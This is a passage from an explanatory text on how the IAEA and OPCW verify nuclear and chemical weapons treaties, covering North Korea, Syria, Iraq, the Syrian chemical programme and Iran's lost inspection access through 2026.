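Inspectors cannot tell from the ratios who brought the particles, when they arrived, or how much material was in the building, because a few particles could come from a bomb's worth of uranium or from one contaminated shoe. Iran said that highly enriched particles at its plants had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan, and the agency's later analysis supported this for most of them. Finding no nuclear particles on a cloth is only weak evidence that no nuclear work took place if the state has had time to replace the floor.

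The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes how inspectors followed up an odd result. At a small research reactor in 2008 and 2009, they found uranium particles that did not match any material Syria had reported. Syria suggested that the particles came from laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but further samples supported neither explanation. Syria then admitted that staff had prepared tens of grams of a uranium compound without reporting it, using yellowcake (uranium ore concentrate) from a plant at Homs. In 2011 inspectors took samples at Homs, found nothing that contradicted the new account and returned the matter to routine inspection.

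### North Korea's account of its plutonium

When inspections began in North Korea in 1992, the government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 g. Inspectors took wipe samples from equipment at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon, as well as samples of the plutonium and the waste.

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then acts as a clock. If *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms divided by the number of plutonium-241 atoms still left, the time since separation is approximately

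*t* = 20.6 × ln(1 + *R*) years

The figure 20.6 is the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2. In samples from 1992, ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 would mean someone had separated the plutonium about one, two and three years earlier, so a single separation in 1990 could not produce all three.

The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the declared plutonium, so there had to be more plutonium, more waste or both than North Korea had declared. But the samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. Outside estimates ranged up to about 10 kg, more than one significant quantity.

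Inspectors needed the rest of the waste to measure the discrepancy. American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea might have hidden it, and when North Korea refused to admit inspectors there, the Board reported the matter to the Security Council in 1993. The analysis had exposed a false declaration within months, but governments had no agreed way to force the state to correct it, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

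### Images, trade records and intelligence

Inspectors need to know which building to enter before they can wipe its surfaces for samples, so IAEA analysts look for places that don't fit what a state has declared. They buy images from commercial satellites, the best of which can show objects about 30 cm across, and compare pictures from different dates. A new fence, a large power line or a pipe to a river may suggest what a building is for. Reactors are easier to recognise than enrichment plants because they need a lot of cooling.

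Analysts also read scientific papers, company reports and news. In 2004, publications by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority led the IAEA to experiments with uranium and thorium that Egypt had not reported. The quantities were small, and the agency found no sign of a weapons programme. Trade records can also help. If one country reports exporting special equipment and the buyer has declared no plant that would use it, the agency can ask where the equipment went. Some companies also tell the agency about suspicious orders.

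Other governments sometimes give the agency intelligence it could never obtain itself, such as photographs taken inside a building. These governments may have reasons to exaggerate, and they rarely explain how they got the information. A later scandal over spying among the UN inspectors in Iraq made many states more suspicious of this help.

In a State evaluation, a group of IAEA staff combines all this with the inspection results. Suppose a state declares no enrichment work, but its engineers publish papers on fast-spinning rotors and one of its companies tries to buy very strong steel. Satellite images then show a new hall with a large electricity supply. Each of these could have an innocent explanation. The staff would ask the state to explain and, if its agreements allow, send inspectors to wipe surfaces in the hall. The staff then add the results to the evaluation, where they may remove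 the suspicion or lead to further questions.

IAEA staff check outside information against what they can establish independently before relying on it. In early 2003 the United States gave the agency documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. Staff compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. One of the documents, a letter dated October 2000, had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. In March the agency told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

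Staff also need to know whether two reports come from separate sources. Suppose they think there is a one in ten chance that a building is a reactor, or odds of 1 to 9. They then receive a photograph that is three times as likely if the building is a reactor as if it isn't, a report of a cooling pipe that is five times as likely, and a wipe result that is four times as likely. If these clues are independent, the odds rise to 60 to 9, or 87 per cent. If the photograph and the report of the pipe came from one informant who could have invented both, they should count as a single clue. Even if that clue is given the higher factor of five, the chance falls to 69 per cent. The IAEA doesn't publish figures like these, so outsiders can't check how much weight it gives each clue.

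### The reactor at Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building that no inspector had ever seen, near the Euphrates at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following month the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published satellite photographs and cautiously supported the idea that the building had been a reactor, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Other experts disagreed.

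The IAEA did not receive the evidence from other governments until 2008. By then Syria had removed equipment from the ruins, buried the rest and levelled the site. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and told them that the building had been for missiles. The agency then compared this explanation with evidence from several sources:

- **Images.** Commercial pictures from 2001 to 2007 showed a building similar in size to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Photographs from two governments, taken after the bombing, showed what looked like a reactor's central hall, shielding and fuel pond. The agency bought a radar image itself, and it agreed with the photographs as far as its resolution allowed.
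- **Water.** The river pumps could have cooled a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat. Syria said they supplied a water treatment plant 5 km away, but Syria connected the pumps to that plant only after the bombing.
- **Purchases.** Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria said it was for hospitals, but the shipping papers gave its use as acid filtration. The commission stopped the deliveries after the bombing.
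- **Particles.** Wipes and other samples contained processed natural uranium. Syria said it came from the Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely from the shape and distribution of the particles. There was graphite too, which such a reactor would need in very pure form, but the grains were too small for a test of purity.

In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It added that absolute proof was impossible in such cases and that it had to draw reasonable inferences from everything it knew. It reached no conclusion on three other sites that might have been connected to the reactor. The Board found Syria in breach of its agreement that June, but Syria still did not answer the main questions.

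Inspectors took samples at those three places in 2024, shortly before the fall of President Bashar al-Assad. They found many particles of natural uranium at one of them, some consistent with the conversion of ore concentrate into uranium oxide (Arms Control Association, 2025). The new government agreed to unrestricted access in June 2025 but said it had no information that could explain the particles, according to Ynet's *UN finds uranium traces at Syria nuclear site destroyed by Israel*.

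The explanation came the following year, after Syria told the agency about another site on 17 July 2026. Inspectors visited it in August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel had been watching a storage place it called "Site 99" for two years, and that a US official said the material there included yellowcake. Inspectors measured about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at the newly declared site. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026) puts the amount in fuel rods at 55 tonnes. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes of fuel, so the rods would have been roughly one full load.

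Excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, the agency established that one of the three related sites was for converting uranium or making fuel, and that Syria had planned to reprocess fuel at another. A reactor of this type makes about 1 g of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. If it ran at 25 megawatts for 300 days a year, it would make about 7.5 kg annually, nearly a significant quantity.

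These discoveries strongly support the agency's 2011 inference, but the agency still described the building as "very likely" a reactor (Reuters, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Grossi called the reactor a very serious proliferation concern but told reporters that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

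On 9 September the Board ended its finding of non-compliance with no votes against. Britain's representative asked for further updates on where the material had come from (Farrey (2026), in *Syria*). Britain and the European Union also urged Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force. The agency did not see the uranium for almost 19 years after the bombing, until a new government revealed it.

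### The dispute over judging states individually

State evaluations influence how much inspection each country receives under the individual plans that replaced the standard rules. Supporters of this State-level approach, including the United States and most European countries, say it focuses effort where the risk is greatest. Under the old rules, inspectors spent much of their time in Canada, Germany and Japan but visited Iraq only twice a year.

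Russia began to criticise the approach strongly in 2012, and Argentina, Brazil, Iran and others also raised questions. They objected that countries with the same legal duties could receive different treatment, and feared that a rival government could use false intelligence to trigger more inspections of an innocent state. A country's "cooperation" is particularly hard to judge, since a government that disputes a request on legal grounds might look uncooperative.

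Bias could also grow unintentionally. Suppose one in every 50 visits to honest states produces a puzzling result. An honest state that receives 100 visits will have two such results on average, while one that receives ten will probably have none. If staff visit the first state even more because of those two results, their original suspicion will seem confirmed. They can reduce this problem by comparing states by the number of puzzling results per visit.

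The IAEA replied in a 2014 document for its member states. It said that it had the same objectives for every state with a comprehensive agreement and used six technical factors to decide how to meet them. It also said that staff check information from other governments before using it, that they give the state concerned a chance to explain, and that political opinions about a government play no part.

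This answers the legal objection fairly well, but other governments have to trust the agency on much of the rest. The evaluations are confidential, so Russia and other outsiders can't check whether the agency treats two similar countries alike. An anonymized comparison of inspection effort in countries with similar industries would provide some evidence. Returning to uniform rules would make unequal treatment easier to see, but it would also let a state predict where inspectors won't look.

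### Cases found early, found late and wrongly suspected

The known cases give a mixed picture of how well these methods work.

| State | Undeclared activity | What exposed it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Repeated plutonium separation | IAEA samples | 1992, within months of the first inspections |
| Egypt | Small experiments with uranium and thorium | Scientific publications read by IAEA staff | 2004, in some cases more than ten years after the work |
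| Iraq | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | Defeat in war, then inspections guided by intelligence | 1991, about a decade after the enrichment programme began |
| Libya | Purchase of centrifuges and a bomb design | Foreign intelligence and Libya's own admission | 2003, years after the purchases began |
| Syria | Reactor and its fuel | Foreign intelligence, then a new government's disclosure | 2007 for the reactor, 2026 for the fuel store |

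The IAEA did best in places its inspectors could already enter or where scientists had published their work. In the three cases in which a state hid whole facilities, the agency depended on a war, another government's intelligence or a confession. South Africa also revealed its own programme, in 1993. It had secretly dismantled its seven nuclear devices by 1991, the year it joined the NPT, according to SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute.

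None of the five states in the table had an Additional Protocol in force when its activity was discovered, so these cases provide little evidence of how well the agency can search with the wider access it gained after 1997. They also cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many secret programmes have gone undetected.

Iraq is also the clearest case of a wrong suspicion. By December 1998, when the inspectors left, the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce a useful amount of weapon material. The agency had no key nuclear disarmament questions left, according to a document published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. No inspections took place under the Security Council's resolutions for the next four years, and the United States and Britain came to believe that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

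Inspectors returned in November 2002 with the right to enter any site immediately. They measured radiation along roads, took environmental samples and interviewed scientists. The United States claimed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but the inspectors found drawings and records showing that engineers wanted them for rockets. The IAEA's director general reported to the Council five times between 19 December and 7 March (IAEA, 2003). By the last report, inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

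The agency could not prove that nothing was hidden, and it asked for more time. It was much better placed to detect a new nuclear programme than it had been in 1991, because inspectors had spent years reconstructing the old one and knew which people, equipment and sites a new one would need. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

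## Verifying the ban on chemical weapons

The ingredients of chemical weapons are often ordinary industrial goods that factories buy by the tonne, whereas nuclear inspectors look for materials that few organisations own and that can matter in amounts of a few kilograms. The OPCW therefore can't rely on one method for its three jobs. Its inspectors could watch almost every step as states destroyed their declared weapons. In the chemical industry, they can visit only a small share of plants each year. After an alleged attack, they have to reconstruct what happened from soil, blood, metal fragments and witness accounts.

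### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Eight states declared chemical weapons, totaling 72,304 tonnes of chemicals and nearly 418,000 other items, mostly unfilled munitions (OPCW, 2025). Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. One of the eight asked the OPCW to keep its name confidential, though outside experts generally identify it as South Korea.

Inspectors first went to the storage sites, where they counted the shells, bombs and tanks, sampled some of the contents and attached seals. They checked the seals and the count again when the weapons reached the destruction plant. Workers there burned the chemicals or mixed them with water or other substances that broke them down.

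While a plant was destroying weapons, a team of inspectors stayed on site and worked in shifts, because the chemicals could not be measured after they were destroyed. The inspectors watched the process through windows and cameras, read the plant's instruments, and took samples to confirm what was entering the reactor and that none of it survived. If a plant received 1,000 shells with 3 kg of mustard agent in each, the scales and flow meters should have shown close to 3,000 kg entering the reactor, with the rest left in the shells as residue, which workers then burned out. If the instruments showed only 2,700 kg, the contents of about 100 shells would be missing.

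Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of April 2012, but inspectors could report how much remained, so most governments treated the delay as a problem of cost and engineering rather than cheating. Inspectors also confirmed that states had destroyed 74 declared weapons factories and converted 23 to peaceful use. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports 3,518 weapons-related inspections up to August 2025.

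Some of this work continues because armies left weapons behind in the two world wars. In China, teams had recovered 170,762 abandoned Japanese chemical weapons by October 2025, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of 133,659 of them.

### Inspecting chemical companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so chlorine is legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb. Because inspectors can't measure intentions, the treaty's negotiators sorted the chemicals that worried them most into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their civilian uses.

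- **Schedule 1** covers chemicals with almost no civilian use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks.
- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals with modest civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and dyes, but it is also one step away from mustard agent.
- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

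States must also declare other plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals. The threshold is 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons. Many of these plants have equipment that can make only one harmless product. But some make pesticides or medicines in small batches, and could fairly quickly use the same equipment to make a weapon ingredient.

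The OPCW's figures for 2024 show how few inspections it carries out relative to the number of sites. The last column shows how long it would take to visit every site once at that year's rate.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Time to visit them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
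| Other production plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

Staff choose which Schedule 2 sites to inspect by assessing the risk of the chemical and the plant. For Schedule 3 sites and other plants, a computer makes a weighted random choice, which also spreads the visits among countries. If every plant in the last group were equally likely to be chosen, each would have a 3 per cent chance of a visit in a year and a 27 per cent chance in ten years.

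The treaty also limits how many of these visits one country must accept. For Schedule 3 sites and other plants together, the yearly maximum is

3 + 5 per cent of the country's declared sites

or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 sites can receive eight visits. A country reaches the limit of 20 at 340 sites, so one with 1,000 would get no more. Western governments have generally wanted more attention to flexible plants, wherever they are. China, India and some others have replied that the scheduled chemicals are more dangerous and should come first.

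Inspectors give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 site and five days for a Schedule 3 site or other plant, where the visit normally lasts no more than a day. They tour the plant, compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They also took samples in six of the 200 inspections in 2024. They can set their portable instrument to show only matches with a list of relevant chemicals, so the company doesn't have to reveal its other products.

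In 2024, inspectors mostly found problems with paperwork. In 108 cases they recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Another 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and three plants should not have been on the inspection list. Inspectors recorded no unresolved doubts about compliance. This is modest evidence that the plants they visited were complying, but a state wanting to make weapons could use a plant it had never declared.

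An accounting system like the one for plutonium would not work for common chemicals. In 2023 members traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. Even if every company measured as accurately as the IAEA expects of a uranium fuel factory, with an error of 0.3 per cent, the uncertainty would be about 1,700 tonnes, which is more than Syria's entire declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. The actual records are much worse. For 567 of the 807 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that year, the sending and receiving countries' declarations didn't match. Different customs rules and reporting periods can cause this, so a mismatch is weak evidence of cheating. Chlorine isn't on any schedule, and the world makes tens of millions of tonnes of it a year.

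The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), its then head, Fernando Arias, set out a plan to return to that number in 2027. This would cut the average interval between inspections of a site from 25 years to 21.

### Investigating an alleged attack

The OPCW can open an investigation only if a state or one of the organisation's governing bodies asks for one. Once investigators have a mandate, they try to reach the site quickly, because rain, sunlight and cleaning destroy evidence.

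Investigators need a chain of custody for each sample, a complete record of who took it, where, and who has held it since. They photograph the spot, put the sample in a numbered, sealed container and sign for every handover. If nobody can account for the container for a day, someone could have added the chemical then.

Investigators can't always take the samples themselves. In September 2024 Ukraine reported a toxic chemical in a trench near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, and Ukrainian staff collected a grenade shell and two soil samples. An OPCW team interviewed witnesses and checked the time, place and camera data in the digital files before accepting that the chain of custody was intact.

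The OPCW then had two outside laboratories from its approved network analyse the samples independently. Both found CS, a tear gas that police may use but that is banned as a method of warfare. In such cases, staff split a sample into portions and can add control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, without telling the laboratories which are which. A false finding would then require the same mistake at both laboratories. Splitting does not protect against someone contaminating the soil beforehand, which is why the chain of custody matters so much.

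Sarin breaks down quickly outdoors but binds to proteins in the body, where laboratories can find traces for weeks, so blood can be better evidence than soil. Investigators also interview survivors and doctors separately and compare the symptoms they describe. Nerve agents cause tiny pupils and convulsions, while mustard blisters usually appear hours later. Witnesses may have talked to each other or support one side in the war, so investigators check whether their accounts match the physical evidence.

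Bomb fragments, craters and damage to buildings can show how a chemical was delivered. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in northern Syria. The OPCW's fact-finding mission judged the town too dangerous to visit, but its staff attended autopsies in Turkey and obtained samples from both sides. Even the samples supplied by the Syrian government contained sarin.

To conclude that someone used a toxic chemical, the mission needs "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than proof in a criminal court. In two reports in 2024, it found too little evidence to meet that standard for three alleged attacks in Syria in 2017.

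### Naming the attacker

Finding sarin in a victim's blood doesn't show who released it. To establish that, investigators may need flight records, the locations of military units, and evidence of who gave the orders and where the chemical came from. The fact-finding mission had no authority to determine who was responsible.

In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed both the Syrian armed forces and the Islamic State group. It found the same unusual impurities in the sarin used in the Khan Shaykhun attack and in ingredients from Syria's declared stockpile. It also concluded from the crater that an aircraft had dropped the bomb, and held the government responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, objected that the investigators had never visited the crater and said the bomb could have exploded on the ground.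 Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, which ended in November 2017.

Supporters of the investigations turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to have its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia argued that the treaty gave inspectors no such power and that the decision interfered with the Security Council's role. Supporters replied that the members may act to uphold the treaty, and that a ban means little if attackers expect to remain anonymous.

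The OPCW's power to name attackers doesn't extend to every country. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), Arias explained that members would never have accepted a general right to name them. Where the power doesn't apply, the staff can help a national investigation if the state asks, but members would have to approve an independent one case by case. The OPCW's findings on the grenades in Ukraine therefore don't name who used them.

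The new team had issued four reports by early 2024. It blamed the Syrian air force in three of them for attacks with sarin or chlorine, and Islamic State in the fourth for firing mustard shells at the town of Marea in 2015. Syria never let the team in while President Bashar al-Assad was in power, so the team relied on witnesses abroad, earlier samples, images and outside experts.

The OPCW's most disputed case was Douma, near Damascus, where 43 people died in April 2018. Its fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used chlorine as a weapon. Two former inspectors disagreed, and one had written an engineering assessment suggesting that people had placed the chlorine cylinders by hand. Russia and Syria cited this as evidence that the attack was staged. OPCW investigators said the two men had not seen much of the later evidence. In 2023 the attribution team considered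 the staging theory, had specialists model the damage to the cylinders and roofs, and concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders. This analysis answers the objection well, but much of the evidence remains confidential, so outsiders have to take some of the findings on trust.

The OPCW cannot punish anyone. After the first findings, its members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. OPCW staff also give evidence to a UN body that prepares cases for courts.

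### What Syria declared and what it hid

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin rocket attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's count. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Syria gave up its chemical weapons under a US-Russian deal. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and a total of 27 production facilities.

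Syria was at war, and removing its chemicals took until June 2014. Syrian convoys took them to the port of Latakia, and ships carried them abroad. An American crew neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States disposed of the rest. The OPCW eventually verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared.

OPCW staff soon doubted Syria's declaration. They compared it with documents, interviews and samples, and recorded each contradiction as an "outstanding issue" for Syria to explain. In November 2018, for example, inspectors at the Barzah research centre detected a chemical from a group that includes breakdown products of nerve agents. Six years later, Syria had still not explained it satisfactorily.

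Under this pressure Syria amended its declaration 20 times. It admitted to another production facility, four research sites, many more munitions and work on six more chemical agents. By the end of 2024, inspectors had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. They kept reporting that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete, but they couldn't say where the missing weapons were.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government promised inspectors access. OPCW staff had information about more than 100 possible weapons sites in addition to the 26 that Assad's government had declared. Reaching them was slow because some were in mined or violent areas and Syria lacked the money and equipment to protect the teams. In early 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

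The inspectors' main discovery, in May 2026, was dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and thousands of pages of documents, at several sites near the coast and in central Syria, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Some of the rockets were the type that hit Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). At the Security Council, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame.

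In August, Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs while OPCW staff verified the work, the first such destruction there since 2014 (Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026)). The OPCW had agreed that weapons too dangerous to move could be destroyed faster on site, as long as the teams preserved evidence of past attacks. Inspectors found more suspected production or weapons equipment in early November, shortly before the OPCW announced that it would pause its operations in December because it lacked money.

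Critics of the 2013 deal say that Assad used it to avoid air strikes and kept enough chemicals to continue gassing people. The sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, more than three years after the deal, supports their view. Defenders point out that he lost 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and the declared factories, and that armed groups might otherwise have captured some of them during the war. Both arguments have merit, but nobody can weigh them precisely until inspectors know how much he hid.

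The repeated inspections also left the new government a list of specific questions, because the staff had never accepted the declaration. But inspectors worked under Assad's government for more than a decade without finding the hidden bombs. They had regular access to declared places and some suspected ones, while the government controlled visas, escorts and most of the documents. Showing that an account is false is much easier than finding a bomb in an unknown building, and the decisive help came from the new government, which wanted the weapons found.

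### The inspection no state has requested

Under the treaty, any member can ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at a building inspectors didn't know about, and that state has no right to refuse. An on-site inspection under the test-ban treaty needs a vote of approval, but a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it.

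The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. After they arrive, it must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours and let them in within 108 hours. While they wait for access, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site. They then have up to 84 hours to inspect it, under managed access rules that protect unrelated secrets.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. One explanation is that the threat of an inspection is enough to deter cheating, so no state has needed to request one. This is hard to test, because successful deterrence leaves no evidence. Deterrence plainly failed in Syria, but a 2013 decision already let inspectors there visit sites that other members identified, which made a formal challenge less necessary.

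Another explanation is that requesting an inspection is too risky for the accuser, which might have to reveal how it learned about the site. The accused state could have about five days between the notice and the search, which may be enough to remove a small laboratory's equipment. If inspectors then found nothing, the accused state would appear innocent. It could also retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites.

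Governments' behaviour fits this explanation better. In its yearly compliance reports, the United States has accused several members of violations without requesting a challenge inspection. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the nerve agent, but didn't ask for an inspection in Russia. The amounts involved were tiny, so inspectors might well have found nothing.

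States also have less confrontational options. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, used the same article of the treaty to ask Sudan about alleged chemical attacks in its civil war. Sudan replied, and the states began a dialogue under the Executive Council. This kept the matter open with little political friction, but it didn't send inspectors to Sudan.

Challenge inspections have gone unused for so long that governments may hesitate to request one, since the first request would now look like an extraordinary accusation. The same thing happened to the IAEA's special inspections. Some specialists have suggested starting with a routine, low-stakes case to make the procedure seem normal, but a government would still have to volunteer to go first. OPCW inspectors still train for a challenge inspection, practising how to negotiate access, document a site and handle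 evidence.

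## What can be concluded when access is lost: Iran from 2021 to 2026

IAEA inspectors in Iran had measured almost all the declared uranium before they lost access to it, whereas inspectors in Syria were looking for weapons they had never seen. The IAEA lost access in stages, and each stage left a different gap in what the agency knows.

### What inspectors could see under the 2015 deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep at most 300 kg of it as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. The Security Council asked the IAEA to monitor these commitments for as long as they lasted (resolution reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

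In January 2016 Iran also began applying its Additional Protocol, although it never ratified it. The deal went further than the protocol in several ways:

- Inspectors could enter the Natanz enrichment plant every day, and instruments there continuously measured how highly Iran was enriching the gas.
- For 20 years, cameras and seals would cover the manufacture of centrifuge rotors, the fast-spinning tubes that separate the isotopes.
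- For 25 years, inspectors would keep track of the uranium ore concentrate that Iran produced or bought.
- If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, a joint commission could settle the dispute, and the whole process could take at most 24 days.

A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges and uranium. Inspectors tracked both from their sources, so Iran would have had to hide a second supply of each, as well as the plant itself.

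Critics of the deal said that 24 days was long enough to clean up a suspicious site. Supporters replied that uranium particles are very hard to remove. Inspectors later found traces at places Iran had used before 2003, which supports that reply. The critics had a better case about work that involves no nuclear material, such as testing a bomb's electronics, because it might leave nothing for a laboratory to find.

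### Losing track of the centrifuges

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits a year later, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and allowing the deal's extra monitoring. The agency's cameras kept recording in the centrifuge workshops for a time, but Iran held the recordings and would release them only if the parties revived the deal. In April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

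In June 2022 the Board of Governors criticised Iran for not explaining the uranium traces. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras that the agency had installed under the deal. About 40 others stayed in place because they were part of ordinary safeguards, and inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants and measuring the uranium there.

By 2025 the agency therefore had a good account of Iran's enriched uranium but did not know how many centrifuges Iran had made. The number of centrifuges matters because uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs little further enrichment to reach weapon grade. If each machine has the capacity that outside experts usually assume, fewer than 200 of Iran's advanced centrifuges could turn this uranium into enough weapon-grade material for one bomb in about a month.

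In 2021 Iran also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities and went back to an older rule, under which design information was normally due 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA holds that Iran cannot drop the current rule on its own, and says Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule.

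### The finding and the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. The same day, Iran told the agency that it had a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to let inspectors in immediately.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the agency cancelled the visit. It still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and Israel's strikes continued until 24 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

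Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities. The agency's access to them since then has depended mainly on whether the 2025 strikes hit them.

| Facilities | Number | Access since the strikes of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit, with nuclear material inside | 7 | None |
| Khondab research reactor, hit during construction | 1 | None |
| New Isfahan enrichment plant, also attacked according to Iran | 1 | None |
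| Not hit | 13 | 12 visited at least once by February 2026; only the Bushehr power plant after that |

### The Cairo arrangement and the second war

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. At undamaged facilities, the agency would give advance notice and inspect as before. Iran would first report on the condition of the bombed facilities and the nuclear material there, and the two sides would then discuss how to check the report.

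The first part worked to some extent. Inspectors returned to Bushehr and to four facilities in Tehran that autumn, but Iran refused other visits that they had announced. It told the agency that any cooperation depended on a decision by its Supreme National Security Council. In November, the IAEA told the Board that it had not received the report on the bombed sites.

On 28 September, the old UN sanctions on Iran returned under a clause of the 2015 deal, though Iran calls their return "null and void". The Board passed another critical resolution on 20 November, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

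In early February 2026 the agency's analysts saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, and Iran refused a request to inspect the tunnels. Grossi attended talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped.

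A memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June briefly offered a way to restore inspectors' access. Under a final deal, Iran could dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian version of an agency report. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports that Grossi thought the memorandum itself required access, while Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

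### How much uranium is out of sight

The agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began. The table covers the 9,040.5 kg in the form of uranium hexafluoride. Another 834.4 kg was in other forms. The figures for uranium-235 are maximums, because the agency reports enrichment "up to" each level.

| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
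|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5, or 1.5 if it counts as highly enriched |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |

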